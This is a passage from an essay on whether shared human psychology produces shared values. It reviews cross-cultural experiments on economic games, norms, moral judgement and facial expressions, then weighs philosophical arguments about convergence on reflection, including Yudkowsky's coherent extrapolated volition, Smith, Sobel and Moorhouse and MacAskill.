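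Henrich and colleagues therefore estimated the most profitable offer in each society where the pattern of refusals allowed it. Average offers were higher than this nearly everywhere, though the Hadza and one group of Sangu farmers in Tanzania came close to it. Ordinary risk aversion could not explain the excess. Even the Shona of Zimbabwe, whose offers required the least risk aversion to explain, would have had to value a 50% chance of about nine dollars at four cents. Pessimism about refusals could explain more, since the average offer in several groups was just above the highest offer that anyone seemed likely to refuse.

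The dictator game removes the fear of rejection, because the second player has to take whatever the first gives. The Orma still gave 31 percent, compared with 44 percent in the ultimatum game. The Tsimane gave 32 percent compared with 37, and the Hadza 20 percent compared with 33. Caution therefore probably explains some of the generosity in the ultimatum game, but not all of it.

### Punishing people who give more

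Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Simon Gächter (2008) studied 1,120 students in 16 cities. Students are similar in age and education everywhere, so those factors were less likely to explain differences between the cities. The students played in groups of four for ten rounds. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put in a common fund. For every token in the fund, each member of the group received 0.4 tokens, so a contributor lost 0.6 of each token while the group gained. Each player would end the round with 32 tokens if everyone contributed everything, and with 20 if no one contributed anything.

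In one version of the game, players could pay a token after each round to deduct three tokens from another player. People in every city punished those who contributed less than they did, with broadly similar severity. But in some cities, including Muscat and Athens, players also spent a good deal punishing people who had contributed as much as they had or more. This was rare in Boston, Nottingham and Copenhagen. With punishment available, the average contribution ranged from under 6 tokens in Athens to 18 in Boston.

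Punishing generous contributors was more common where surveys found more tolerance of tax evasion and fare-dodging, and where the rule of law was weaker. The motive might have been revenge. Players did not learn who had punished them, but those who had contributed little could guess that it was a high contributor. Some may also have resented people who made them look stingy. So a willingness to punish cheats, often cited as part of shared human nature, supported cooperation in some cities but did little for it in others, depending on how much people also punished generous contributors.

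### One norm psychology and eight societies

House, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2019), in *Universal norm psychology leads to societal diversity in prosocial behaviour and development*, tested whether a tendency to follow norms that develops in everyone could explain why people behave differently in different places. They studied 255 adults and 833 children aged 4 to 17 in Berlin, Phoenix, La Plata in Argentina and Pune in India, and among the Shuar of Ecuador, the Wichí of Argentina, the Hadza and the people of Tanna in Vanuatu.

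Everyone played the same simple dictator game. They could take two rewards and leave none for an absent, anonymous person of about their own age, or take one and leave one. Before choosing, they watched a short video in which a local adult thought aloud about the two options. In the generous version, the adult called the equal split right and the other choice wrong. The selfish version reversed this, and in the neutral version the adult called both "ok". The adult never made a choice, so viewers had no behaviour to copy.

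The adults saw only the neutral video before choosing. About 54 percent of those in Phoenix chose the equal split, compared with 20 percent of the Shuar and the Hadza. Everywhere except among the Hadza, the researchers then showed the adults the generous and selfish videos and asked which was more correct. Those who picked the generous video had about five times the odds of having split equally.

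Among adults who gave the same answer about the videos, those from societies that more often endorsed generosity were more likely to split equally. We would expect this if people follow local norms as well as their own opinions. But the comparison covers only seven societies, and the estimate is imprecise enough that the true effect could be very small. The adults also judged the videos after making their choices, so some may have endorsed whichever video justified what they had just done.

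Children who saw the neutral video became more like the adults around them with age. The youngest children in Berlin and La Plata were the least likely to share equally, although adults in those cities were the most likely to. Children's choices began to track those of local adults at about age eight, and did so reliably from about ten. Older children in Pune and Tanna were exceptions, sharing less than adults did. Adults in both places disagreed about which video was correct, and the researchers suggest that this left children without a clear norm to learn.

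In six of the societies, other children saw the generous or the selfish video. House and colleagues estimated that the generous video multiplied the odds of an equal split by about 4.3 and the selfish one by about 0.37. If 30 percent of a group would otherwise have shared equally, about 65 percent would do so after the generous video and 14 percent after the selfish one. The effect of a stranger's brief remarks was thus comparable to the difference between children in Phoenix and Shuar children.

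A statistical model in which responsiveness to the videos developed the same way everywhere also fitted the data better than one in which each society had its own pattern. This supports the idea of a shared norm psychology, but not conclusively. The study included only 58 Shuar children, divided among three videos, so it could have missed real differences. Children in Berlin and Phoenix responded reliably by age four, while children elsewhere began to do so at around six to eight. The researchers suggest that the younger children in those two cities may just have been doing what they thought an adult wanted. There was modest evidence that responsiveness increased with age for the generous video, and none for the selfish one.

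The study is still the most direct evidence that a common mechanism can produce different behaviour, because the experimenters changed the norm themselves and the children's choices changed with it. It does not show that the mechanism is innate. Cecilia Heyes, who thinks people acquire many of their mechanisms for social learning, could reply that adults in all these societies correct and praise children, so children everywhere learn to pay attention to rules.

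### Whether children accept any norm

If children accepted all norms equally readily, their shared psychology would not limit what a society could teach them. *Social norms and cultural diversity in the development of third-party punishment* (2020) tested this with 603 children aged 4 to 14 in six societies, who could punish another person's choice after hearing different norms about punishing. Children began to punish in middle childhood, and this behaviour developed similarly across the six societies.

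According to ASU News' *A universal human psychological response* (2020), one video told children that it was good to punish selfish choices and bad to punish generous ones, and another told them the opposite. In four of the six societies, children came to punish selfish choices more than generous ones by the age of nine or ten. In those four, the video in favor of punishing selfish choices also had a stronger effect than the other video. So some norms may be easier to teach than others, as in the model of conformity, where one norm has a slight inborn advantage. But children of nine have already learned a lot about selfishness at home, so the advantage need not be inborn.

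*Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review of research on child development, finds that young children are markedly selfish in many sharing tasks. It concludes that children everywhere learn prosocial behaviour from the norms around them, but that those norms vary greatly in content and strength.

Adults continue to adjust their behavior. *Children adjust behavior in novel social environment to reflect local prosocial norms* describes research by Smith and colleagues, who followed Hadza as they moved between camps. The camps continued to differ in how much people contributed to a common fund even as their members changed. Fixed individual differences in generosity would not easily explain this, unless generous people kept seeking each other out. If newcomers adopt the habits of the camp they join, a person could be generous one year and stingy the next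 without a change in their underlying psychology.

### Intentions and accidents

Moral philosophers and lawyers in the West usually treat a deliberate wrong as much worse than an accident. Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues (2016), in *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions*, tested whether people everywhere agree. They read short stories to 322 people in eight small-scale societies, Los Angeles and a Ukrainian village. The stories involved theft, violence, poisoning a water supply and breaking a food taboo. In one version of the theft story, for example, a man knowingly takes another person's bag, and in the other he mistakes it for his own.

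People in every society studied took intentions or circumstances into account to some degree, but the two Western groups gave them the most weight. On the Fijian island of Yasawa, whether a theft was deliberate made little or no difference to people's judgements. Societies also differed in which excuses they accepted and for which offences. Barrett and colleagues suggest that the strong Western emphasis on intention may be a fairly recent cultural norm.

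The word "fundamental" in their title may be too strong. *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* points out that people everywhere judge some matters by actions and outcomes alone. Americans punish a drunk driver who kills a child more severely than one who gets home safely, even if both were equally reckless. Societies could therefore share the ability to consider intentions but differ in when they think intentions matter.

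Rita McNamara and colleagues (2019) compared people on the Fijian island of Yasawa, who consider it improper to speculate about what others are thinking, with Fijians of Indian descent and North Americans. Unlike the other two groups, the Yasawans judged harmful accidents more severely than failed attempts to do harm. But when the researchers first asked them to think about people's thoughts instead of their actions, they judged the failed attempts more severely than the accidents. This suggests they could already weigh intentions, since a short exercise is unlikely to have given them that ability.

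Shared rules of judgement can also make people disagree. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* found that adults in five small-scale societies and two large ones generally condemned a wrong less if it happened long ago or far away, or if a local authority said it was acceptable. If chiefs in one district approve of beating a disobedient servant and chiefs in the next forbid it, a shared tendency to defer to authority will lead people in the two districts to disagree about the beating.

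### Who should die

In a sacrificial dilemma, somebody has to decide whether to cause one death to prevent others. The largest study of such choices is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should kill. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2018) collected about 40 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The potential victims varied in number, age, sex, fitness and social status, in whether they were people or pets, and in whether they were crossing legally.

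Visitors worldwide generally had strong preferences for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. But the preference for the young was much weaker in a group of mostly Asian countries, and the preference for humans over pets was weaker in a group that included much of Latin America. People in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more lenient towards pedestrians who crossed illegally.

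The visitors chose to take part and were disproportionately young, male and educated, so they did not represent their countries. The design also forced them to discriminate. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) added the option of treating the potential victims equally, most people preferred cars to ignore characteristics such as age and sex. Someone who would save a child over an old man if forced to choose may still think the car should ignore age, and the original website could not record that opinion.

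Awad and colleagues also asked 70,000 people in 42 countries about three versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill five workers. In the first, a man can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In the second, the side track loops back, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one worker. In the third, the man has to push a large stranger off a footbridge into its path. About 81 percent of participants accepted the sacrifice in the first case, 72 percent in the second and 51 percent in the third. The order was the same in essentially every country, but overall approval varied. Approval of pushing the stranger was lower where people find it harder to leave their existing relationships and form new ones, perhaps because seeming untrustworthy does people more harm there.

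Bence Bago and colleagues (2022) tested the reasons for this order with more than 27,000 people in 45 countries. In every group of countries, participants were less willing to approve of a killing if the agent had to use physical force on the victim. Intention clearly strengthened this effect in Western countries, but the evidence was uncertain elsewhere.

Nearly all these people were internet users, but *Small-scale utilitarianism* found that horticulturalists in Nicaragua also readily accepted sacrificing one person to save several. So the number of lives seems to matter to people well beyond the societies where philosophers invented these puzzles. The common order is good evidence that people respond to the same features of a case. But as with the common ranking of values, people in different countries can share the order and still disagree about whether to allow the push.

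### Reading faces

*The Psychological Unity of Humankind* describes shared facial expressions as a "startling confirmation of evolutionary biology", since people had no obvious need to use the same face for the same emotion. The best-known evidence comes from Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen, who worked in the late 1960s with the Fore of Papua New Guinea, some of whom had very little contact with outsiders. They told people a short story, such as one about a man whose child has died, and asked them to choose the matching photograph from three. Adults chose the expected face more than 90 percent of the time for happiness and around 80 percent for sadness, anger and disgust. Guessing would have given 33 percent. The adults could not reliably distinguish fear from surprise. When Fore people posed expressions for the camera, American students mostly recognised happiness, sadness, anger and disgust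 but had trouble with fear and surprise.

Choosing from three photographs may exaggerate agreement, because a person can eliminate the faces that do not fit. Maria Gendron and colleagues (2014) instead asked Himba people in a remote part of Namibia to sort photographs of six expressions into piles by what the person pictured was feeling. The Himba consistently grouped the smiling faces together, and to some extent the wide-eyed and the neutral ones, but they did not sort the rest into the expected emotions. They often described what a face was doing, such as laughing or looking, where Americans named a feeling.

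Westerners usually see a gasping face with wide eyes as frightened. Carlos Crivelli and colleagues (2016) found that adolescents in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea matched it with anger and threat. When asked which face was threatening, the adolescents chose the gasping face over the scowling face that Westerners chose.

These studies used posed photographs, and real expressions might be more alike across societies. In 2021 Alan Cowen and colleagues published an analysis of six million online videos from 144 countries. One computer program recognised 16 kinds of facial expression, and others identified the context, such as a wedding, a sports event or fireworks. About 70 percent of the pattern linking expressions to contexts was common to 12 regions of the world. But the expression program was trained on the judgements of English-speaking raters in India, so the analysis could not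 show whether people elsewhere read the same movements differently. People also choose which videos to upload, and a video does not show what the people in it feel.

Yudkowsky's claim that the same expressions signal the same emotions in every known culture is therefore too strong. The smile is the best example in its favor, and similar occasions do seem to produce similar expressions in many places. But a 2019 review led by Lisa Feldman Barrett found that even people in large modern societies scowl only about 30 percent of the time when they are angry, and that they also scowl when they are concentrating. Even if expressions were universal, agreement would depend more on whether the same occasions prompted them. The camp member and the shopkeeper might scowl identically, but the camp member would be scowling at the father with the antelope and the shopkeeper at the clerk.

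### The problem with Western samples

Most psychologists had not looked for such differences because they studied the people nearest to them. In *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan argued that these people, whom they called WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic), are a poor basis for claims about humanity. They cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96 percent of participants came from Western industrialised countries, which have about 12 percent of the world's population. They added that WEIRD people are often at the extreme end of the range, as in some economic games, so psychologists who generalise from them may be describing an unusual case.

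In the Müller-Lyer illusion, a line with outward-opening fins at its ends looks longer than an equal line with arrowheads. In a study published in 1966, American students did not see the two as equal until the line with arrowheads was about a fifth longer, while San foragers in southern Africa were hardly fooled. A common explanation is that people who grow up among rectangular buildings learn to read such angles as the corners of rooms. If culture could change something as basic as how long a line looks, there seemed little reason to assume that moral judgement was universal.

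Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone challenged this example in 2025. They pointed out that birds also fall for the illusion, as do fish, which don't grow up in houses. Children born blind see it soon after surgery gives them sight. It also works with curved lines, and for people who feel the lines with their fingers. Amir and Firestone argued that the old results from different societies were inconsistent and that the methods left room for bias, since fieldworkers had to explain an odd task through interpreters. On this evidence, the illusion is probably not a product of Western surroundings, although its strength might still vary between societies.

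The challenge means that a reported difference between societies needs as much checking as a reported universal, especially where researchers measured the difference once, decades ago, in small groups. It does not affect the complaint about samples. A psychologist who tests only students in Boston cannot know whether a result holds in Muscat, and the results on punishment show why that matters.

### Different values or different beliefs

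If a Machiguenga man offers 15 percent and an Aché man offers half, they may have different values. Or they may want the same things but have different beliefs about what the other player will accept, whether the money is theirs, or what kind of situation they are in. Few of these experiments can distinguish between these two explanations.

The name of a game can change how people play it. Henrich and colleagues cite experiments in which students contributed less to a common fund when they thought of it as a "Wall Street game" than when they thought of it as a "community game", although the payoffs were identical. The change of name presumably did not change the students' values. People in different societies may likewise interpret the same game differently. The Orma recognised the common fund as a *harambee*, a local collection for projects such as schools and roads, to which richer households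 should give more. Wealthier Orma contributed more to the fund but did not offer more in the ultimatum game, which did not remind them of a harambee. A general trait of generosity would not explain this difference.

People's answers to moral dilemmas can depend on their beliefs about the facts as well as their values. A person who refuses to push a stranger off a footbridge to stop a trolley may think it wrong to use him, or may doubt that his body would stop it. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* (Astuti and Bloch, 2015) discusses a real example from Madagascar. People there believe that incest brings catastrophe even if the couple did not know they were related, that the catastrophe can strike innocent people, and that the whole community has to repair the damage. Astuti and Bloch found that the same people understood the role of intention when they reasoned about other wrongs and about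 blame for incest itself. They treated preventing a disaster as a separate question from who deserved blame, so an outsider who looked only at their beliefs about the catastrophe might wrongly conclude that they ignore intentions.

Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by asking participants what they expect others to do, or by using a dictator game, in which the recipient cannot refuse the offer. But for many social norms, the distinction between preferences and beliefs is unstable. House and colleagues define a social norm as a rule that people follow if they believe that enough others follow it and expect them to do the same. Suppose everyone in two villages will give to a common fund if they expect at least half of their neighbours to give. Everyone gives in the first village because they expect nearly everyone else to, while nobody gives in the second because they expect almost no one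 to. The villagers have the same preference and differ only in their beliefs. Since both beliefs are correct, teaching each village the facts about itself would not make them behave alike.

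## Would shared machinery make values converge on reflection?

If a researcher asked the people of both villages where they would rather live, they might all choose the village where everyone gives. Their behaviour would then be a poor guide to what they want. Some people think that most disagreement about values is like this, and that it would disappear if everyone knew more and thought for longer. The claim that human minds are alike suggests an argument for that view:

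1. People's values come from mental mechanisms that all humans share.
2. Where people's values differ anyway, the cause is error or a difference in circumstances.
3. Ideal reflection would correct the errors and undo the effects of the circumstances.
4. So on ideal reflection people's values would agree.

Hardly anyone defends the argument in this bare form, but many people seem to rely on parts of it. The second premise leaves out heritable differences in the strength of shared mechanisms. It also uses "circumstances" loosely. A farmer wants rain and a holidaymaker wants sun, but each would want what the other does if they swapped places. Upbringing is a circumstance too, and it is much less clear that reflection could undo its effects.

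### Yudkowsky on what people would want

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with Fred, who wants a diamond. He asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but the diamond is in box B. In a sense, Fred wants box B, since he would choose it if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky uses "volition" to mean what a person would want under better conditions.

In a harder case, Fred has decided to murder Steve. He says he wants to stop Steve from hurting people, but really he hates Steve. He believes hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become a person who doesn't hate anyone. If Fred would be horrified by his plan once his hatred had faded, Yudkowsky does not count the murder as part of Fred's volition.

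Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, applies this idea to everyone at once, and the AI would act where the resulting wishes agreed. The extrapolated people would know more, think faster, and be "more the people we wished we were", which covers cases like Fred's hatred. They would also have grown up farther together, because people develop their values around others, and Yudkowsky doesn't want the AI to predict what each person would become alone in a padded cell.

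The proposal allows for disagreement among people's wishes. Yudkowsky measures agreement by the strength of wishes as well as their number, so a strong, settled preference of 10 percent of humanity might block a weak, confused preference of 60 percent. He requires less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. For example, if our remote future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons we can't understand, that is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but it may be a good reason to stop anyone destroying the cheesecakes we have. Where the future depends on decisions people haven't made yet, the AI should leave the options open. If humanity's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it should call a programmer or shut itself down.

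Yudkowsky thought it quite unlikely that there was a single moral theory for everyone to discover. So a failure to converge would not refute CEV, though it would leave the AI with little to do. In the essay, he already had second thoughts about the rules for agreement, because they might make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design with a better one.

Yudkowsky's 2008 essays on morality give more reason to expect agreement. In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Bob thinks abortion is wrong and Sally thinks it is permissible. Yudkowsky argues that Bob can be mistaken about what his own morality implies. Bob may have false beliefs about what a fetus is aware of, or a confused idea of consciousness that distorts his concept of a person. His religious upbringing may still influence him even though he no longer considers it a good guide. Sally can make similar mistakes.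 Yudkowsky thinks they should presume that they share a moral frame of reference until they have evidence otherwise. He considers it extreme to say of another human that "we are only different optimization processes". In his view, even a psychopath shares the frame if, fully informed, he would take a pill that made him care about others.

That is a sensible presumption for a conversation, since most moral disputes involve some factual error that the parties could usefully discuss. But it is weak evidence about what disagreement would remain after they had corrected all the errors. Several readers pointed out that the pill could work the other way, and suspected that many ordinary people would take a pill to become psychopaths if it carried few social penalties, especially if they saw it as a defence against others. Another asked whether Yudkowsky would tell a homosexual person that, fully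 informed, they would take a pill to change their orientation. This reader worried that a believer in psychological unity can dismiss anyone who still disagrees as defective. The claim that undamaged people would converge would then be true by definition.

The philosopher Richard Chappell, whose objection prompted the essay, agreed that morality involves standards common to all fully reasonable agents. But he thought argument cannot persuade some humans, so Bob could be wrong even if no information would change his mind. On that view, we can infer little about whether there is a right answer from the fact that actual people would never agree.

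### Smith on fully rational agents

The philosopher Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that people have reasons for action only if the desires of all fully rational agents would converge, and that we can have some confidence that they would. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, sets out what Smith means by full rationality. A fully rational agent has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, imagines the options vividly, reasons correctly about means and ends, is not depressed or apathetic, and tries to make his desires coherent and justified. None of these conditions specifies what the agent must end up wanting, so convergence would be a substantive finding rather than part of the definition.

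In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains that he needed the desires of every possible rational being to converge. If everyone who exists happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would depend on who happens to exist. Convergence due to shared human machinery would be accidental in the same way. Smith's claim therefore does not depend on shared evolution, and if he were right that rationality alone produces agreement, the argument from shared machinery would be unnecessary.

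Smith supported his optimism with history, arguing that moral argument tends to produce agreement and that disputes that once seemed hopeless have ended. Sobel replies that arguments have often succeeded because they relied on factual mistakes, addressed people who were in no position to object, or came from persuasive speakers. Many depended on religion, which Smith thought had held back moral reasoning. To support his claim, Smith would need cases in which radically different cultures came to agree because of facts and logic. Real deliberation offers some evidence on this, but no real discussion comes close to Smith's conditions.

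Smith also has to explain why rational people could still prefer different drinks. He treats such a preference as part of a person's circumstances, so a beer drinker can agree that he would have a reason to go to the wine bar if he preferred wine. Sobel accepts this for tastes but not for ideals, a distinction he takes from the philosopher Allan Gibbard. Gibbard dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it. But he opposes cruelty unconditionally, and wants not to be cruel even if he comes to want to be.

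Suppose the camp member considers what he should do if he had grown up as a shopkeeper and wanted to keep his meat for his family. If sharing is a matter of taste to him, he can say that in that case he should keep it. If sharing is an ideal, he will say that he should share the meat even then, and the shopkeeper may disagree. Sobel concludes that rational agents would have to agree both on their ideals and on which of their preferences are ideals. That would include personal ideals, such as dressing fashionably, which people may hold without thinking everyone else should.

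Smith now accepts that his 1994 argument for convergence fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names recall Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each carefully considers the other's premises and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger becomes a utilitarian, while Shcanlon comes to believe in duties that people could justify to each other. Smith can't say which of them reasoned badly without first assuming which values are correct, which is the question he wanted convergence to settle. In 1994 he had blamed such stalemates on group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he found no independent way to identify either.

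Smith's new argument starts from the nature of agency. An ideal agent reliably does what he has most reason to do. The agent's success is fragile if his later self might undo his work or other people might interfere. Smith therefore proposes that ideal agents want everyone to be able to gain knowledge and satisfy their desires, and want not to interfere with anyone's use of these abilities. On his view, a person without these desires is open to rational criticism.

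A ruthless ruler could reply that he needs other people not to interfere with him, but that this gives him no reason to leave them alone. Smith answers that an ideal agent lives among other ideal agents, so nobody's success depends on being the strongest. But the ruler may not care whether he is an ideal agent in this sense. Even if Smith's argument works, it guarantees only limited agreement. Ideal agents would still have to balance helping, not interfering, and their other desires, and the argument doesn't show that they would all give these the same weight.

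### One dose of medicine

Suppose two parents each have a dying child, and there is only one dose of medicine. Both follow the rule "save my child". They have the same mechanism for loving their children, and neither is mistaken about anything, but they want the dose to go to different children.

Philosophers call such desires *de se*, meaning that their content refers to the person who has them. Sobel gives the example of two people who each want the larger slice of cake. Smith counts people as converging when their desires have the same *de se* content, so the two parents already converge in his sense. People could therefore meet his standard completely and still fight over the medicine. Evolutionary theory would also lead us to expect such cases, because selection favours caring about one's own children and not about children in general.

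The parents might still agree about what to do. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that they spill the medicine if they fight. If they are equally strong, each child has a 40 percent chance of getting it. A lottery gives each child a 50 percent chance, so both parents should prefer the lottery even if neither cares about the other's child. But if one parent would win 70 percent of fights, fighting gives that parent's child a 56 percent chance (0.8 × 0.7). The stronger parent would have to care about fairness or the other child to accept the lottery.

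Knowledge could also solve the problem without changing anyone's values, by enabling someone to make a second dose, which both parents would want. An AI that followed CEV would find no agreement about which child to save, but strong agreement about producing more medicine. This solution doesn't work for things that people can have only at someone else's expense. For example, if two people want to be chief of the same camp, creating more camps would not give both of them what they want.

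### Values that people learn

A reader who thought Yudkowsky had overstated psychological unity imagined a "something maximizer", a machine that makes as many copies as it can of whatever object it is given. If two machines with identical hardware are given a paperclip and a pencil, neither has made a mistake, and learning more only makes them better at producing paperclips and pencils. The reader suggested that experience might likewise fill in some human values, perhaps irrevocably. For example, people raised in different cultures disagree about whether it is better to die with honour or live in disgrace.

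Unlike these machines, humans have many values and can use some to criticise others. A man who hates a neighbouring people may learn that his teachers lied about them and give up the hatred because he also cares about truth. The paperclip machine has no other value that could lead it to reconsider.

But people may judge their upbringing by standards they got from it. Learning where a value came from also does not show that it is mistaken. If the camp member found out that his people share meat only because a slight majority happened to do so five hundred years ago, he might still value sharing it, just as people go on loving the place where they happened to be born.

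The third premise of the argument is therefore doubtful, because it is unclear what would be left after undoing the effects of circumstances. A human who had never learned anything from anyone would not be a neutral judge of values and would probably be unable to judge them at all, so reflection has to start from people whose circumstances have already shaped them.

Yudkowsky's condition that people grow up farther together might help values converge, since people who share a future can come to share values. But the result may depend on which group is larger. In the earlier model of conformity, 94 percent of one camp and 6 percent of the other favour sharing after twenty generations. Suppose the camps then merge and children learn from everybody. If the sharing camp supplies 60 percent of the people, about 59 percent of the merged camp favours sharing at first, and sharing takes over. If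 it supplies 40 percent, only about 41 percent does, and sharing dies out. People come to agree in both cases, but on opposite norms. Yudkowsky allows that humanity might not want to count some social pressures, possibly including conformity, but people could also disagree about which pressures to leave out.

### How much small differences matter

Suppose next that Anna and Ben know all the facts and have the same two concerns, neither of which refers to the person who has it. They differ only in how much weight they give to each. For example, Anna gives pleasure a weight of 0.6 and knowledge a weight of 0.4, and Ben does the reverse. Someone has to divide a fixed stock of resources between the two goods.

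If value is linear, so that twice the resources produce twice the value, Anna's ideal is to spend everything on the first good. That is worth 0.6 to her and 0.4 to Ben. Ben's ideal would be worth 0.6 to him, so Anna's ideal gives him 0.4/0.6, or 67 percent of his best.

If there are diminishing returns, the difference matters much less. Let the value of each good rise with the square root of the resources spent on it. If *x* is the share spent on the first good, Anna wants to maximise

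0.6 × √*x* + 0.4 × √(1 − *x*)

Her best choice is *x* = 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 69 percent. This is worth about 0.67 to Ben, whose own ideal would be worth about 0.72, so he gets 92 percent of his best. The same calculation for other weights, and for an equal split, gives these figures:

| Weights | Ben's share of his best if Anna decides, linear | If Anna decides, square root | With an equal split, linear | With an equal split, square root |
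|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 96% | 99.9% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 67% | 92% | 83% | 98% |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 11% | 22% | 56% | 78% |

So how much a difference in values matters depends on its size and on how value grows with resources. It can also depend on whether one good is worth anything without the other. If Anna doesn't care about knowledge, and Ben thinks pleasure is worthless without it, Anna's ideal has no value to Ben even if both have diminishing returns.

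The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raised this problem in *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024). Some writers fear that a powerful AI with slightly wrong values would produce a future that is worthless to us. Carlsmith asks whether they should be equally afraid of other humans, whose values may also differ from theirs. If small differences are disastrous when a powerful optimiser acts on them, it isn't obvious why the differences between humans should be small enough to avoid disaster. The calculation suggests that both fears depend on the same assumptions about how value grows and which goods are missing. Because of their shared machinery, other humans are more likely than an arbitrary mind to value most of what one cares about, even if they weigh it differently.

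### Where reflection starts and which way it goes

The calculation treated each person's weights as fixed, but reflection could change them. In *Convergence and Compromise* (Forethought, 2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill compare people reflecting on their values to walkers who set out from the same spot. After ten metres the walkers are still close together, whichever way they went, but after a hundred miles slight differences in direction take them far apart. Likewise, people today may agree as much as they do only because none of them has reflected very much.

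A simple model shows what this picture assumes. Suppose each round of reflection moves a person's position on some question by one unit, up or down at random. Two people who start together will typically be about √(2*n*) units apart after *n* rounds, or 14 units after 100 rounds and 141 after 10,000. If each round also draws each of them a tenth of the way back to a position that human psychology favours, the typical distance levels off at about 3.2 units, however long they reflect. Shared machinery could provide such a pull. But if the machinery has different settings in the two people, so that their favoured positions are 20 units apart, they will end up about 20 units apart even if they started in the same place.

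We don't know which version is more like moral reflection. The order in which people consider cases might also matter. Suppose the shopkeeper notices that he blames the clerk for favouring a cousin but excuses the hunter who favoured his children. He could decide that favouring one's family is wrong and condemn both, or that it is natural and excuse both. Either choice would make his views more coherent. He may condemn both if he happens to meet the cheated stranger first, but excuse both if he meets the hunter's children first.

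Giving people more information may not make their values converge. In a 1994 paper, Sobel questioned whether anyone could be fully informed about the lives they might lead. To compare two lives fairly, a person would have to know what each is like from the inside. But part of what it is like to live in a traditional Amish community may be never having known any other life. Someone who remembers other lives cannot have that experience, and forgetting each life before trying the next would make them hard to compare. *Against Utilitarianism*, a LessWrong post about Sobel's paper, considers what this means for CEV. Sobel's argument makes it doubtful that there is a single ideal self to consult, though a better-informed self might still give useful advice.

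In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), the philosopher Sharon Street argued that selection has influenced our values so deeply that it would be a remarkable coincidence if they matched moral truths independent of us. She concludes that a person's reasons always depend on the values they already have. In later work she discusses an ideally coherent Caligula, who knows all the facts, makes no mistakes in reasoning and wants above all to make others suffer. Street denies that he must have some reason to stop, though most people feel otherwise. On her view, everyone else still has excellent reasons to stop him, and shared evolution could explain why there are so few people like him. Rationality would not guarantee that humans agree after reflection, and if they did, it would be because they started out alike.

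Some philosophers accept that values depend on the person but still hope to identify a person's true values by idealising them. *On the limits of idealized values*, an earlier essay by Carlsmith, finds three problems with this view, which he had been inclined to hold:

- It may be circular, because a person needs values to decide which idealised version of themselves to trust.
- It may be indeterminate, because different ways of idealising a person could give different answers.
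- It may be too passive, because it treats a person's values as something to discover when they are partly something to decide.

Carlsmith thinks reflection can still show people that they have chosen bad means to their ends, and that they can choose to give some weight to what a wiser version of themselves would say. But he thinks they cannot forever defer to the self they would become, because they have to help make that self.

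CEV partly addresses path dependence. Yudkowsky uses "spread" to describe cases where an extrapolation could come out several ways, and he wants the AI to be cautious about acting on wishes with a lot of spread. If the shopkeeper would condemn nepotism on half the paths and excuse it on the other half, the AI should not act on either view. But the programmers still have to decide which paths count, and Yudkowsky admits that different starting designs might lead to different final ones.

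### Partial convergence and trade

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would converge on the right values and act on them, whether or not objective moral truths exist. If such truths exist, they may be so strange that people who learn them don't care, or people may avoid learning them. If none exist, Moorhouse and MacAskill see no reason for people to converge exactly, given how many choices are left open. Even two utilitarians who want to produce as much pleasure as possible would need to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain can have them.

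They think people's ultimate aims have less in common than their present agreement suggests. Nearly everybody values health and wealth, partly because these are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who wants to maximize people's pleasure can therefore work happily with someone who wants to satisfy people's preferences. With much more powerful technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss, which the second would consider a poor life.

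Moorhouse and MacAskill set a demanding standard, which is whether humanity will achieve most of the value it could. People could fall short of that and still agree to end famine and torture. Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about partial convergence, because if some people care about the right things, they may be able to trade with the rest. Suppose most people want a pleasant civilisation in the Milky Way, and a minority want as many happy lives as possible, wherever they are. If the majority keep the Milky Way and the minority take the other galaxies, both groups can have nearly everything they want.

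Such trades work best when people want different things. Two groups who both value worship above all, but worship different gods, have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Anna and Ben face the same problem if their values are linear. Every unit they move from one good to the other helps one of them exactly as much as it hurts the other, so no trade can benefit both. They could do better only if a single activity provided both goods, such as a life both blissful and wise.

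Great wealth may not make people much more generous, even if they run out of things to buy for themselves. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, roughly 6 percent of what their wealth would earn at a 5 percent return. Some selfish desires, such as wanting more shrines to oneself, may also have no limit. Trade also exposes people to threats. For example, someone who cares about animals is vulnerable to a person who threatens to torture them. MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1 percent of what it could be. He now puts it at 5 to 10 percent, an estimate based more on judgement than on measurement.

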